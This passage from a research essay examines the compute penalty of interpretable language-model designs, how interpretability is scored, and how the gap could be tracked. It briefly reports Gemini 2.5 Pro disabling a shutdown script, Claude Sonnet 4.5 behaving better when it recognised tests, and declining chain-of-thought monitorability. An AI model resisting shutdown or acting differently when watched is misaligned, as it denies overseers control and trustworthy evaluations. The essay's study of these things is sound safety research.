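The model's training loss was about 3.3 nats. At about that loss on the worked example's curve, the rise of 0.01 nats corresponds to about 5% of training compute, and the rise of 0.07 to about a quarter. Removing most of the connections therefore sacrifices little capability. But once the simplified model is cut to about as many connections as the original had weights, it no longer works well.

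In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% improved the predictions, meaning that removing them would have raised the loss on average. Excluding connections whose effect might be due to chance still leaves tens of percent, which implies tens of millions of helpful connections in a model with 2.9 million weights. About 2.4% of the connections, or eight million, account for 90% of the total benefit. That is nearly three times the number of original weights, and reaching 99% takes about 45 million connections.

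Turner and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the findings about neurons, because they used transcoder features and a very small model. They suspect that a different way of dividing up the model would need fewer connections, for instance one that treats all the tokens of one language as a group instead of listing each token's effects separately. But they found interference even in the direct path from input tokens to output tokens, where every unit already has a clear meaning, so better labels can't remove it. This also suggests that a design with sparse weights might still be worth a compute penalty, because sparse weights directly limit the number of connections and readable neurons in an ordinary model do not.

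### Paying for readable reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can read these steps for signs of deception or cheating without looking inside the model. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be just as capable and easier to monitor, but it takes more compute to run. In December 2025, OpenAI called this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

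Suppose the large model has 100 billion weights and generates 1,000 tokens per answer, while the smaller one has 20 billion weights and needs 8,000 tokens. At two operations per weight per token, the large model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer and the smaller one 3.2 × 10¹⁴, so the tax is 1.6×. However, if both models trained on two trillion tokens, the smaller one took a fifth of the training compute, a saving of 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The extra compute per answer would cancel that saving after about eight billion answers. For a developer that has already trained both models, using the smaller one takes more compute from the first answer.

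Written reasoning is useful for monitoring only as long as models do their important thinking in it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is also less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team thinks this decline makes it more urgent to develop monitoring methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The smaller model's tax in the example would also double, to 3.2×, if the large model needed only 500 written tokens.

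## How interpretability is scored, and where the scores disagree

The designs tested so far use extra compute to make models interpretable in different ways. Sparse weights give smaller circuits, a concept layer gives named contributions to each prediction, and MoE-X gives neurons that match facts about a chessboard. There is no common measure of how well people can understand a model, so we can't tell whether a design that needs 3× the compute is a better choice than one that needs 1.3×. Researchers have proposed many measures, based on the size of an explanation, the accuracy of predictions made from it, the effect of interventions, the judgement of human readers, or success at a practical task. These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, and several give high scores even to networks that have learned nothing.

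### The size of an explanation

OpenAI's circuit score measures interpretability by circuit size, because a short explanation is usually easier to follow than a long one. The score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in the circuits for 20 Python tasks. A geometric mean keeps one large circuit from dominating. For two circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the ordinary average is 505 and the geometric mean is 100. Halving the number of edges in any one of the 20 circuits lowers the score by 3.4%, whatever its original size.

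The score is an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because the search may have missed a smaller one. Gao and colleagues compared their pruning program with a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the task. Their program found far smaller circuits at every level of accuracy, but they still had to remove some unnecessary nodes by hand. Comparing two designs by this score therefore requires assuming that the search works equally well on both.

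Gao and colleagues also scored their models by how well each node works as a switch. An explanation of a node only has to cover when it is on, unless the strength of its activity also matters. For this score, they chose a low and a high value for each node in a circuit, replaced the node's activity with whichever value was nearer, and measured the loss on the task. Every circuit had the same loss beforehand, so a lower loss afterwards means that on/off values capture more of what the nodes do.

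The two scores disagree about sparsity. With the total number of weights fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but their nodes were generally harder to reduce to on/off values. A model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would probably score better on circuit size than a model with one in 100, but worse on the on/off test. The on/off results were very noisy, so this is only a trend. Both scores generally improved when the researchers made a model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights constant.

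Part of the disagreement may come from the on/off test. One node in the circuit for closing lists takes one value for text outside any list, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. A person can easily understand this node, but the test penalises it for having three values instead of two.

### Explanations that language models write and test

Large models have too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe each neuron or autoencoder feature, then score how well the description predicts its activity on other text. There are three common versions:

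- **Simulation** asks for the feature's activity at every token. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. This is expensive.
- **Detection** asks which passages contain tokens that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing** presents passages with certain tokens marked, and asks in which of them the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.

The method suits comparisons between designs, such as the one in *Sparse Transformer*, because it works on any network with neurons or features.

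Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score requires a network that has learned anything. They copied the Pythia models, an openly released family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the copies' weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomized networks, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored them by fuzzing.

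In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was smaller in the larger models, which makes the score less useful for them.

A random network can score well because it treats each word consistently. If "Paris" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, the activity that follows will share a pattern each time, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. The resulting feature is easy to describe ("the word *Paris*"), and the description accurately predicts when the feature is active. But the feature comes from the input text, so it isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

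Heap and colleagues found that token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, does separate the trained networks from the random ones. A feature that is active only on "Paris" has an entropy of zero, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks, it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way.

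Entropy can't replace the original score, though, because it was also high in the control, whose features responded to noise. Ranking networks by entropy alone would put those with meaningless features near the top. The researchers call the measure preliminary and don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. In earlier work on chess, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Unlike many ideas in language, useful chess ideas don't necessarily correspond to particular rare inputs.

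### Tests by intervention

An explanation of how a network works should predict what happens when someone changes its activity. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing every value that should be irrelevant or interchangeable if the explanation is right, then checking whether the network still does the task. OpenAI's circuits did not fully meet this strict standard.

Researchers can state the result as the share of the network's performance that remains after scrubbing. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.15 nats on a choice between two answers, where guessing gives 0.69. If the loss after scrubbing is 0.40, the hypothesis accounts for (0.69 − 0.40) / (0.69 − 0.15), or about 54%, of the network's performance.

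Weaker tests replace less of the network's activity, and they can support different explanations of the same network. Activation patching runs the network on two nearly identical prompts and swaps activity between them. Gao and colleagues tried it on a task in which the model must track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping activity never changed the name. The test therefore missed the part of the circuit that copies the name to where the model needs it. In early experiments, circuits scored well on this test much more easily than on a stronger test, but the researchers found them unsatisfying.

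They chose instead to replace each deleted node's activity with its average. They acknowledge that this can put the network into states that never occur naturally, but argue that these states should usually hurt performance, so the test is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. Drori's circuit for a nonsense pronoun task gives reason to doubt this, although Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average.

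Intervention tests also differ in what a method has to find. MIB, a public benchmark from 2025, has one track for finding the components that matter for a task and another for locating a particular variable, such as an intermediate result, in the model. On the second track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. MIB compares analysis methods on a fixed set of models. To compare model designs, researchers would have to apply the same method to different models, and a method that suits one design may not suit another.

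### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked several scores at once by randomising part of the autoencoder instead of the model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's internal state. They fixed one of these at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they trained each decoder direction but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

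They trained these autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared them with fully trained ones on four scores. Two of the scores come from SAEBench and RAVEL, which other researchers developed to evaluate features.

| Score | What it measures | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How closely the autoencoder reproduces the internal state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | Predictions from written explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
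| Sparse probing (SAEBench) | How well individual features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Whether changing features makes a precise edit | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The milder version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 to almost any meaningful direction, so an autoencoder could still learn a good deal. But full training allows much more freedom and hardly raises the scores.

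The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made each list of 100 numbers by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200, some much more common than others. They gave each autoencoder the total number of features and the number usually active. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, the type that OpenAI used on GPT-4, found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce most of the data with the wrong features, and its reconstruction score doesn't show this.

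### What human readers recognise

People are the intended readers of an interpretable model, so their judgement seems the most direct test. Madsen and colleagues ran a study to check whether the concepts in their library, which a language model had named, mean anything to people. For each concept, they listed the words most strongly associated with it, measured by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

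If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about football and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

In the first phase, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a single concept. People gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 55% of the 303 responses and a 3 in 27%, and judged the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. These are percentages of responses, not lists, since about three people rated each list and could disagree.

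In the second phase, eight people rated how well several possible names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

The language model's names scored higher than people's, so fluent but empty names don't seem to be a widespread problem. A wrong name taken from a similar concept still scores 2.72, so most of the useful range lies between about 2.7 and 4, and an average of 3.5 is less impressive than it looks.

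The word lists came from labelled training text, not from activity inside Steerling-8B, so the study tests the concept library and would have given the same results if nobody had trained the model. Madsen and colleagues used four other measures for the model itself, but all depend on the concept layer, so the ordinary baseline has no score. Researchers could instead fit a concept layer to an ordinary model after training and score the combination. The difference between that score and Steerling-8B's would estimate how much training with the layer from the start had added.

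Human ratings of neurons don't have this limitation. Raters in the SoLU experiment judged both the constrained and the ordinary models. But precise estimates require rating many neurons. If about 65% of a model's neurons are readable, rating 60 of them gives a standard error of about six percentage points. Reducing the error to one point would require rating nearly 2,300 neurons, which would take each rater more than 50 hours at the pace of that study.

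### Usefulness on a practical task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team that studies models' internal mechanisms had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead judge its methods by whether they help with concrete AI safety tasks.

Scoring was one of the main reasons. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers didn't know how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful for anything.

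They learned more from testing on tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or features that indicate whether a model recognises a person's name.

Google DeepMind cites an example from Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to this recognition and subtracted it, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on improving their scores.

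Tasks can also test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. A simpler test is to ask someone who has studied a model to predict how it will respond to a new kind of input. Gao and colleagues did this when they predicted that long lists would confuse their model, and researchers can run the same kind of test on dense models.

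But a task may not require any interpretability. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed unsure whether finishing its mathematics problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They never looked inside the network, so a readable network would have earned no credit on this task.

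### What happens when a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. It applies to interpretability scores because the easiest way to build a model with a high score is to train for the score. The table lists ways this could go wrong.

| Score | How training could improve it without making the model easier to understand |
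|---|---|
| Circuit size | Form tidy circuits for the tested tasks and leave everything else tangled |
| On/off values | Split one graded quantity among several switches |
| Written explanations | Make each feature respond to a single word |
| Ratings of strong activations | Move a neuron's unrelated uses into its weak activations |
| Concept contribution | Let large contributions from concepts cancel out, so that the residual decides |
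| Success at a practical task | Exploit peculiarities of that task |

SoLU's designers suspect that something like the fourth happened in their models. The fifth follows from the formula for concept contribution, which adds the absolute values of the contributions. If named concepts add 10 to a token's score, learned concepts subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, the formula gives a concept contribution of 20/21, or 95%. But the concepts cancel out, so the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution. There is no evidence that Steerling-8B does this, but the measure couldn't detect it.

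Madsen and colleagues trained the model on objectives that correspond to three of their four measures. This is sensible engineering, but it makes improvement in those measures weaker evidence of understanding. One of them, concept contribution, can be raised even more easily by deleting the residual, which makes it exactly 1 by definition.

No training objective targets the fourth measure, concept alignment, but it still influenced the design. The researchers chose how often to give the model the correct concept labels during training partly by checking which setting kept alignment high. Selecting a design by its score also inflates the score, though less than training on it does. If a team tries 50 versions of a design and publishes the one with the best score, some of that version's advantage will come from luck or a peculiarity of the score.

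The scores had not revealed that the model responded unreliably to steering, since three of the four measures had drifted only modestly. The researchers compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. Steering expressed the concept more strongly, scoring 1.07 out of 2 compared with 0.91, but the writing was much less fluent, at 0.97 compared with 1.59. Prompting scored higher on the harmonic mean of the two, at 1.16 compared with 1.02. The steering test was informative because nobody had trained the model to pass it, but it too became a training target once the researchers added steering to the later training.

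### The penalty as a function of interpretability

Google DeepMind's team saw no sign that models built to be interpretable would become cheap enough to use at the frontier. Whether that is right depends on how interpretable the model has to be. A concept layer that explains only the last step of a prediction may already be cheap enough, with a plausible penalty of 1.1× to 2× at small scale. A network in which one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, at 100 to 1,000×, is not. The compute penalty therefore needs a second input:

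M(s, L) = C(s, L) / C_baseline(L)

C(s, L) is the least training compute that produces a model with a loss of L or lower and an interpretability score of s or higher. If s is no higher than the baseline's score, M is at most 1×, because the baseline already meets both requirements. M never falls as s rises, because any model that meets a higher minimum score also meets a lower one.

The score s depends on the test used to measure it, and the choice of test can determine which design needs less training compute. For example, researchers could train two designs, each in a mild and a strict version, until all four reach the same loss, then measure average circuit size and the percentage of neurons whose written descriptions predict new activity.

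| Model | Compute penalty | Circuit size (edges) | Neurons described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1× | 800 | 60% |
| Design A, mild | 2× | 200 | 65% |
| Design A, strict | 6× | 50 | 70% |
| Design B, mild | 1.5× | 600 | 75% |
| Design B, strict | 4× | 200 | 90% |

If the requirement is a circuit of at most 200 edges, design A needs 2× the baseline training compute and design B needs 4×. If the requirement is correct descriptions for at least 70% of neurons, design A needs 6× and design B needs 1.5×. Each team could truthfully report that its design takes less compute to make a model interpretable. A developer who needs to meet both requirements would choose the strict version of design B, at 4×. If correct descriptions for 65% of neurons were enough, the developer could use the mild version of design A, at 2×.

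Small errors in the score can also cause large errors in the penalty. Raising the score from 65% to 70% triples the compute that design A needs, yet five points is less than the standard error from rating 60 neurons. Two research groups could therefore report penalties of 2× and 6× for the same models, even if all their other measurements were accurate.

It doesn't make sense to quote a single figure for compute per unit of interpretability, because the figure depends on the scale used for circuit size. In design A, doubling compute shrinks circuits from 800 edges to 200, and then tripling it shrinks them to 50. The first step removes 600 edges and the second only 150, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. On a logarithmic scale, the two steps are equal, since each makes circuits four times smaller, and the second looks only moderately harder because it takes 3× the compute instead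 of 2×. Nobody knows which scale better reflects how hard a circuit is to understand. A statement such as "design A needs 2× to get down to 200 edges" is true on either scale.

Interpretability scores also change as a model's loss falls. More training text enlarged the circuits in OpenAI's sparse models, so lowering the loss while keeping circuits at 200 edges would take a wider network as well as more text. The penalty at a fixed score could then grow with scale even if the penalty for a fixed architecture did not. Guide Labs' measures mostly improved with compute, which would have the opposite effect. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a sweep that records only the loss.

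### Ways to make the scores more trustworthy

Researchers can publish the whole capability–interpretability frontier instead of a single model, as OpenAI did for circuit size. Readers can then apply their own requirement, and a team can't report only the point where its design does best. However, a frontier requires training many models. An IsoFLOP sweep takes 20 to 30 training runs for one version of a design, so four levels of strictness take 80 to 120. Scoring only the best model at each of five budgets would then take about 102,000 pruning runs with OpenAI's procedure. A frontier also has the same faults as the score it uses. In the invented example, design A would dominate the plot for one score and design B the plot for the other.

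One way to avoid some of these faults is to fix a task that requires understanding the model and score how well auditors do it. For example, s could be the success rate of auditors who have a week to find a goal that somebody has trained into the model. They could audit both the constrained model and the baseline, whatever their architectures. But each audit could take skilled people a week, and distinguishing a success rate of 70% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 90 audits per model. AI agents could do many of the audits, but the score would then measure how readable the model is to an AI.

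*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post written in response to Google DeepMind, raises the deeper objection that interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete on task scores with methods that don't use the model's internals. The post argues that this favors research that scores well on the task, which may not be the research that produces understanding. The shutdown investigation supports this worry. An auditing score could partly address it by counting only the improvement over auditors who have the model's text but no access to its internals. If auditors succeed 50% of the time with text alone and 70% with the internals as well, the score would be 20 percentage points.

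Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also disputed its emphasis on near-term results. One argued that major scientific advances rarely have a use that anyone could have specified beforehand. The post accepts that some researchers should keep following their curiosity. It describes a team at Anthropic that uses tasks mainly to check its findings at the end and is wary of letting them guide the research. This use of tasks is also a good way to score designs, because it is hard to train for a task that appears only at the end.

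Several scores are harder to exploit than one only if they have different weaknesses. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders came close to the fully trained ones on all four scores, so averaging the four would not have clearly distinguished them. A more useful step is to include a random network or autoencoder in every comparison and measure improvement over it. On automated interpretability, the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87. The partly random ones were 0.13 short of a perfect score, and full training closed only 0.03 of that gap, or about 23%.

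These remedies work best together. Before training, a team could settle on two or three scores that also apply to the baseline. It could keep one practical task out of the design process, then publish the frontier for each score with a random network as the floor. Of the work described here, the chess experiment with MoE-X comes closest to this, because it scored several designs on two measures at nearly the same loss. It covered only one level of loss, and the models did not all use the same training compute, so it gives values of s but not of M.

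## How the gap could be tracked over time

A compute penalty compares ordinary and interpretable models at one moment. Developers keep finding ways to train ordinary models with less compute, and researchers do the same for interpretable ones. A single measurement can't show which kind is improving faster.

### Two rates of improvement

Suppose that better methods divide the compute the baseline needs for a given loss by g_b each year, and divide what the constrained design needs by g_c. After t years, the penalty is

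M(t) = M(0) · (g_b / g_c)^t

If the two rates are equal, the penalty stays where it was, however fast both designs improve. Take a penalty of 100×, a baseline that becomes 6 times more efficient a year and a constrained design that becomes 9 times more efficient. The penalty falls by a third each year, to 67× after one year and 13× after five, and the designs reach parity after

t = ln 100 / ln(9/6) ≈ 11 years

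Small changes in either rate can shift the date of parity by many years. If the constrained design improved 7× a year, parity would take 30 years, and at 12× it would take less than seven. At 5×, the penalty would grow to about 250× within five years.

Real rates are unlikely to stay constant. OpenAI's researchers left known inefficiencies in their sparse-weight training, so the first improvements could come quickly. But they also argue that sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency. If a 100× penalty could never fall below 10×, it would reach that limit in under six years at the rates above.

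The penalty can also change as models get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1× a year. In the earlier example where the constrained design had an exponent of 0.14 instead of 0.15, that growth would raise the penalty by about 11% a year even if neither design changed. Yearly figures are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same scale.

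### Expressing the penalty as a delay

A penalty is easier to picture as the age of the ordinary model that the constrained one can match. A baseline design from d years ago performs like the current one with 1/g_b^d of the compute, so at equal training compute the delay is

d = ln M / ln g_b

At 6× a year, a 2× penalty is a delay of under five months, a 100× penalty about 2.6 years, and a 1,000× penalty about 3.9 years.

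If both designs improve at the same rate, a design that is 2.6 years behind today will still be 2.6 years behind in 2036, so the delay doesn't predict when the gap will close. If progress on both designs sped up to 36× a year, the delay would halve, but the constrained model would still need 100 times the compute.

The wait until a constrained model can match *today's* baseline depends on g_c instead. If the constrained design improves by only 3× a year, it matches that baseline in 4.2 years without a larger budget. If the baseline improves by 6× a year over the same period, the penalty grows to about 1,800×. That growth matters to a company that wants to sell a readable model at the frontier, but not to researchers who want one as capable as GPT-3.

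### How fast the baseline is improving

The figure of 6× a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share data and methods. It then attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms.

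The result is very uncertain, ranging from 1× to 50× a year. The Llama 2 models alone imply 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20×, so a 100× penalty would mean a delay of 3.3 years at the first rate or 1.5 years at the second. The paper also gives a rate of about 9× a year for the models that got the most capability out of their compute, rather than the most capable models. Both of the paper's rates describe ordinary models, so the example above assumes that 9× also applies to interpretable designs.

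Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's published losses fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The trend combines better methods with larger training runs, so g_b didn't necessarily rise sevenfold. Converting the fall in loss to compute also requires knowing the floor of the loss curve. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 nats and the exponent is 0.15. If the floor is 0.50, a fall of 0.156 takes 27 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.70, it takes about 24,000 times as much. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss as a common measure.

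The curve may bend because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. If gw is right, an interpretable design whose developers worked steadily would have seemed to catch up with OpenAI's baseline in 2024 and 2025, then fall behind in 2026.

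Measures of capability have changed at different times from loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capability began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Much of that growth came from training after pretraining, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The 2026 break in the loss data does not appear in two capability indices, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The article reports that researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

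Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If better methods contribute more than additional compute, an interpretable design's future capabilities depend largely on how many of those methods it can use.

### Which gains a constrained design inherits

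Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better model recipes separately. They took a public model recipe and a public data set from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and data, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so better data helped old recipes too.

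Interpretable designs can probably use better data too, although a concept layer would need somebody to label the new text. But if a design had received all the gains from better data and none from better recipes, its penalty would have grown 3.7-fold in six years, or about 24% a year. A penalty of 1.5× in 2019 would have become 5.6× by 2025.

The two gains multiply to about 44× in six years, or only 1.9× a year. At that rate, a 100× penalty is a delay of more than seven years. Patel and Han tested small models, without later training, and they think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP would not show that benefit.

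Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the history of algorithms. Language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. The individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested in small models accounted for less than 10× in total. They estimated by extrapolation that 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes whose value grows with compute: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and text. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that they left out many recent methods, such as dividing a layer into hundreds of small experts.

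Most interpretable language models are modified transformers, so they inherited the first of those two changes, but they might not inherit the next one. If developers replaced the transformer with a design that scaled better, and the readable layers worked only in transformers, the penalty would rise and keep rising with scale.

Interpretable designs may also improve in ways that don't carry over to larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best in large models because they were scaling up at the time. By the same reasoning, researchers who can afford only small models may find methods that work best in small models. The g_c they measure would then be too high for commercial models.

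A comparison of g_b with g_c also has to calculate both in the same way. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate two ways to calculate a year's gain. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The first calculation uses the compute needed to match the 2026 model with the 2025 methods. If that is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is about 3×. The second starts from a model trained with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that model with the 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5×.

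### Why the published penalties are not a series

The compute penalty was about 1× for SoLU in 2022, between 100× and 1,000× for OpenAI's sparse weights in 2025, and plausibly 1.1× to 2× for Guide Labs' concept layer in 2026. These figures don't show how the penalty has changed over time, because the three designs make different things readable and their developers measured them under different conditions.

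The SoLU study trained models with up to 50 billion weights and asked people to rate neurons. OpenAI trained much smaller networks on Python code and counted the edges in circuits. Guide Labs used web text and scores that require a concept layer. Each of these choices could change the measured penalty more than a year of real progress would. So could the choice of baseline, since switching from a dense model to a good mixture of experts multiplies the penalty by about 3.4 on the figures from the NESTOR experiments.

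The choice of test text can have a similar effect. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, compares the company's training recipe with those of leading open models. To match Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Magic's recipe needs 47 times less compute when loss is measured on private code, but only 15 times less when it is measured on mathematical reasoning. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the saving is larger on mathematics, at 127 times less compute compared with 48 times less on code.

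Calculating g_c requires at least two measurements of the same kind, so none of the published penalties provides a value for it. A lower penalty for a design counts as progress only if the design's interpretability score has not fallen. SoLU's penalty disappeared when its developers added a normalisation step, but that step also let features overlap again.

### What a usable series needs

The simplest requirement is to use the same training and test text every time. This leaves out the gains from better data, but those gains don't change the penalty if both designs benefit equally. An occasional run on newer data would check that assumption. The test text has to stay private, or it will end up in training sets.

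Designs may also start to cut text into different tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Magic avoids the problem by measuring loss in bits per byte of text:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

If one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per four-byte token and another has a loss of 2.5 nats per five-byte token, both losses come to 0.72 bits per byte, so the models predict equally well.

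The baseline, by contrast, has to change. Each year, researchers would adopt the best public design and tune it as carefully as the interpretable one. An old baseline would make the interpretable design look better every year simply because it used newer methods. They would also keep the original baseline as a fixed reference so that they could calculate g_b and g_c separately. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that when gains depend on scale, progress can look exponential relative to one reference algorithm and zero relative to another. This problem affects the penalty less because the penalty compares the two current designs directly.

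Measuring the penalty at several scales would show whether it grows with compute, and need not take much hardware or time. Training both designs at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, with five model sizes at each budget, would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed could do that in just over five days, though tuning would take additional time.

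Researchers could then publish a forecast of a larger run's result before starting it. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes an open project that did this for an ordinary model. The project forecast a loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. Publishing forecasts for both the interpretable and the ordinary design would make it harder to explain away a disappointing penalty afterwards.

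The interpretability test also has to stay fixed, which is difficult when the field disagrees about what to test. Guide Labs used one library of concepts for models of every size, and that library could be reused for years. Guide Labs found that model size and amount of text, treated as separate variables, explained 62–94% of the variation in its interpretability scores, compared with 49–75% for total compute, so repeated measurements should record both. If a language model does the scoring, a newer one may give the same network a different score, so researchers would need to keep the old scorer or rescore the earlier models.

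Researchers have to publish failures along with successes. Suppose ten teams measure the compute penalty of the same design, each with a random error of about 15%. On average, the lowest result will be about a fifth too low, and if only that team publishes, the design will look better than it is.

Even careful measurements would take time to reveal a trend. If each penalty has an error of 15%, the ratio of two years' penalties has an error of about 21%, so a fall of one third in a year would barely stand out. If the constrained design improved by 7× a year and the baseline by 6×, the difference would take about three years to show. Changes in the pace of the trend are harder still to detect. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried its detection method on simulated data that contained no acceleration, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

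### Speed contests as a model

Public contests already track the baseline in roughly this way. In modded-nanoGPT, which began in May 2024, people compete to train a language model the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) to a fixed loss on a fixed data set as quickly as possible, all using eight H100 chips. The records over time therefore measure how fast training improves when the task and hardware stay the same.

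An interpretable track could use the same target loss, data and chips as the ordinary track, but accept only models that reach a minimum interpretability score. Dividing the interpretable record time by the ordinary one would give the penalty in chip time. If, over a year, the ordinary record fell from 180 seconds to 90 and the interpretable record fell from 1,800 seconds to 450, the penalty would fall from 10× to 5×.

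A separate track for interpretable models would also fix a problem in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. Riggs trained bilinear models with the contest's code, using settings that suited an ordinary model. Entrants in the new track would tune the settings for their own designs. They wouldn't need much money, since Riggs's experiments cost about $500 in total.

The contest would need some changes. At 124 million weights, a concept layer like Guide Labs' takes up a large share of the compute, so the penalty would look worse than in a bigger model. Adding a second size class would show the difference. Measuring chip time favours designs that suit current hardware, so it would be important to count FLOP as well. The list of records leaves out failed attempts, so the organisers would have to collect those separately.

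Effort may be the hardest thing to equalise. If hundreds of people work on the ordinary track and five on the interpretable one, the penalty will grow even if interpretable designs are just as easy to improve. AI agents could help, because organisers could give them the same budget on both tracks. An April 2026 study in METR's research *Notes* classifies human and agent contributions to the modded-nanoGPT records.

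### What secrecy hides

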